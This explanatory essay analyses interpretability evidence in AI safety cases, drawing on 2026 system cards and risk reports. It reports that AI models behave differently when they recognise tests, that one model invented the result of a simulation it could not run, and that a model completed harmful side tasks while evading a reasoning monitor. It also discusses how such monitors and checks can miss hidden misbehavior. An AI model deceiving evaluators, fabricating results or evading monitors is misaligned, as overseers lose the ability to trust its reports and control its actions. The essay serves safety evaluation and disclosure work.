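In Bloomfield and Littlewood's terms, the experiment tested the assumption behind the behavioral leg rather than adding a separate leg. It is also an example of forced diversity, because the researchers designed it around a known weakness. They chose most of the vectors for what they seemed to represent, not for their accuracy on a labeled benchmark.

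The vectors themselves were ordinary. The ones from contrasting prompts are closely related to the difference-in-means directions that ranked first for detection on AxBench. A type of tool that does well on a behavioral benchmark can therefore still reveal something that the transcripts don't show. What it reveals also depends on the question researchers use it to answer.

### Internal evidence in the 2026 system cards

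Anthropic has made this experiment a regular part of its testing. The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives it a full section. Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, released in April. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of those results, reports internal signs of awareness of being tested in about 29% of audit scenarios. Suppressing this awareness made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even then, its misalignment rates stayed below those of two earlier models without steering.

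The summary suggests that the model's behavior is more reliable in the other 71% of scenarios. This is reasonable only if the internal tool catches most of the awareness. If it mainly detects the kind of awareness that models put into words, some of the 71% could be cases it missed.

In June, the internal evidence about Claude Sonnet 5 looked more worrying than the model's behavior. Anthropic found that the model's representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that awareness of tests had so far affected its behavior only modestly. These findings are compatible because, as AxBench showed, a direction can detect something very well and still have little influence on what the model does.

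In September, Anthropic had an AI investigator look directly for places where a model's internal state differed from what it wrote or went beyond what its behavior showed. The investigator read transcripts with the help of an NLA, which describes activations in words, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

In one simulated conversation, the model gave good support to a user who had become dependent on it. Nobody had mentioned a test, but the NLA described the conversation several times as a graded exercise. In another conversation, the model claimed to have run a simulation of two game strategies. The model had no tools for running code, and the NLA's descriptions indicated that it was making up the result.

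A careful reader could have caught the invented result from the transcript alone. The NLA's description may add evidence that the model knew the claim was false, which would make it a lie rather than a mistake. But an NLA could also produce such a description by inferring from the text that no simulation was run. NLA descriptions also did not improve predictions in the CHIVE experiments.

The way Anthropic chose the transcripts limits this evidence more. The investigator examined conversations that behavioral monitoring had already flagged as concerning, mostly from an early snapshot of the model. Starting from flagged transcripts is a sensible way to learn why a model did something odd, but it gives little evidence about how often the model hides a problem in a conversation that looks fine.

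Anthropic judged that none of the internal findings indicated significant misalignment. In the same document, it raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low, citing incidents involving model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations rather than the internal findings.

Anthropic's risk reports also show how separate lines of evidence can share an assumption. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview assesses whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether monitoring and security would stop it. Anthropic describes its sources of evidence as "often independent", but both assessments rely on tests of the model's ability to act covertly, so an error in those tests would weaken both. Interpretability plays a small part in the argument, with a limited set of investigations providing further reassurance.

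The August 2026 risk report seems to have the same structure. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside summary, the report's most important claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Many of the later claims depend on this one because they use the absence of observed misbehavior as evidence that there is little misbehavior.

That claim may become harder to defend. In the September tests, researchers told Mythos 5.1 to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that could read its reasoning. In one set of realistic software environments, it succeeded in about 13% of attempts with extended thinking and 22% without, the highest rates for any model Anthropic had released. The researchers had searched for prompts that made it stealthier, so these figures measure how well it can evade the monitor, not how inclined it is to try.

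An internal check would be most valuable in a safety case if it worked even on a model that is good at hiding misbehavior. Validating a tool only on visible misbehavior doesn't show that it can do this. To trust the tool when it finds nothing, researchers have to assume that hidden misbehavior looks similar inside the model, and the validation cases give them no evidence of that.

### What developers should disclose

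Anthropic disclosed a good deal about the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, including where the vectors came from, how it set their strength and which tests showed no effect. A developer that uses internal evidence to argue that a model is safe should report at least the following:

- How it chose the tool, including how many tools, layers and settings it tried and which score decided between them.
- Which data it used for that choice, and whether the labels came from people or language models reading the same kind of transcripts that the behavioral tests produce.
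- Which conversations it ran the tool on, and whether behavioral monitoring had selected them.
- How the tool did where behavior misled, meaning on models with a known fault that nevertheless passed the behavioral tests, along with its false alarms on sound models.
- Every kind of disagreement between the tool and behavior, including those the researchers dismissed as errors, and their reasons for dismissing them.
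- What an observer with the same transcripts and no tool concluded.

Some of this evidence may be too sensitive to publish, but outside reviewers can still see it. For its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic gave unpublished evidence to its internal stress-testing team and to METR, an independent evaluation organization. Both wrote reviews that agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the level of risk but questioned some of its arguments and evidence.

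The tool's record on cases where a model's behavior was misleading deserves the most attention, and even a fairly small test of it could be useful. In the illustrative example, out of ten unsound models that had passed the behavioral test, the independent check would flag about eight and the repeating check would flag one or two. If researchers counted a tool as independent when it flagged five or more, they would misjudge either tool only about 1% of the time.

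The ten models would have to differ enough to count as separate cases, with faults planted by several training methods, because AuditBench and later studies found that a tool's success depends heavily on how researchers plant the behavior. Even then, the result would apply only to planted faults. A developer would still have to argue that the tool works as well on a fault that arose on its own and that no behavioral test has exposed.
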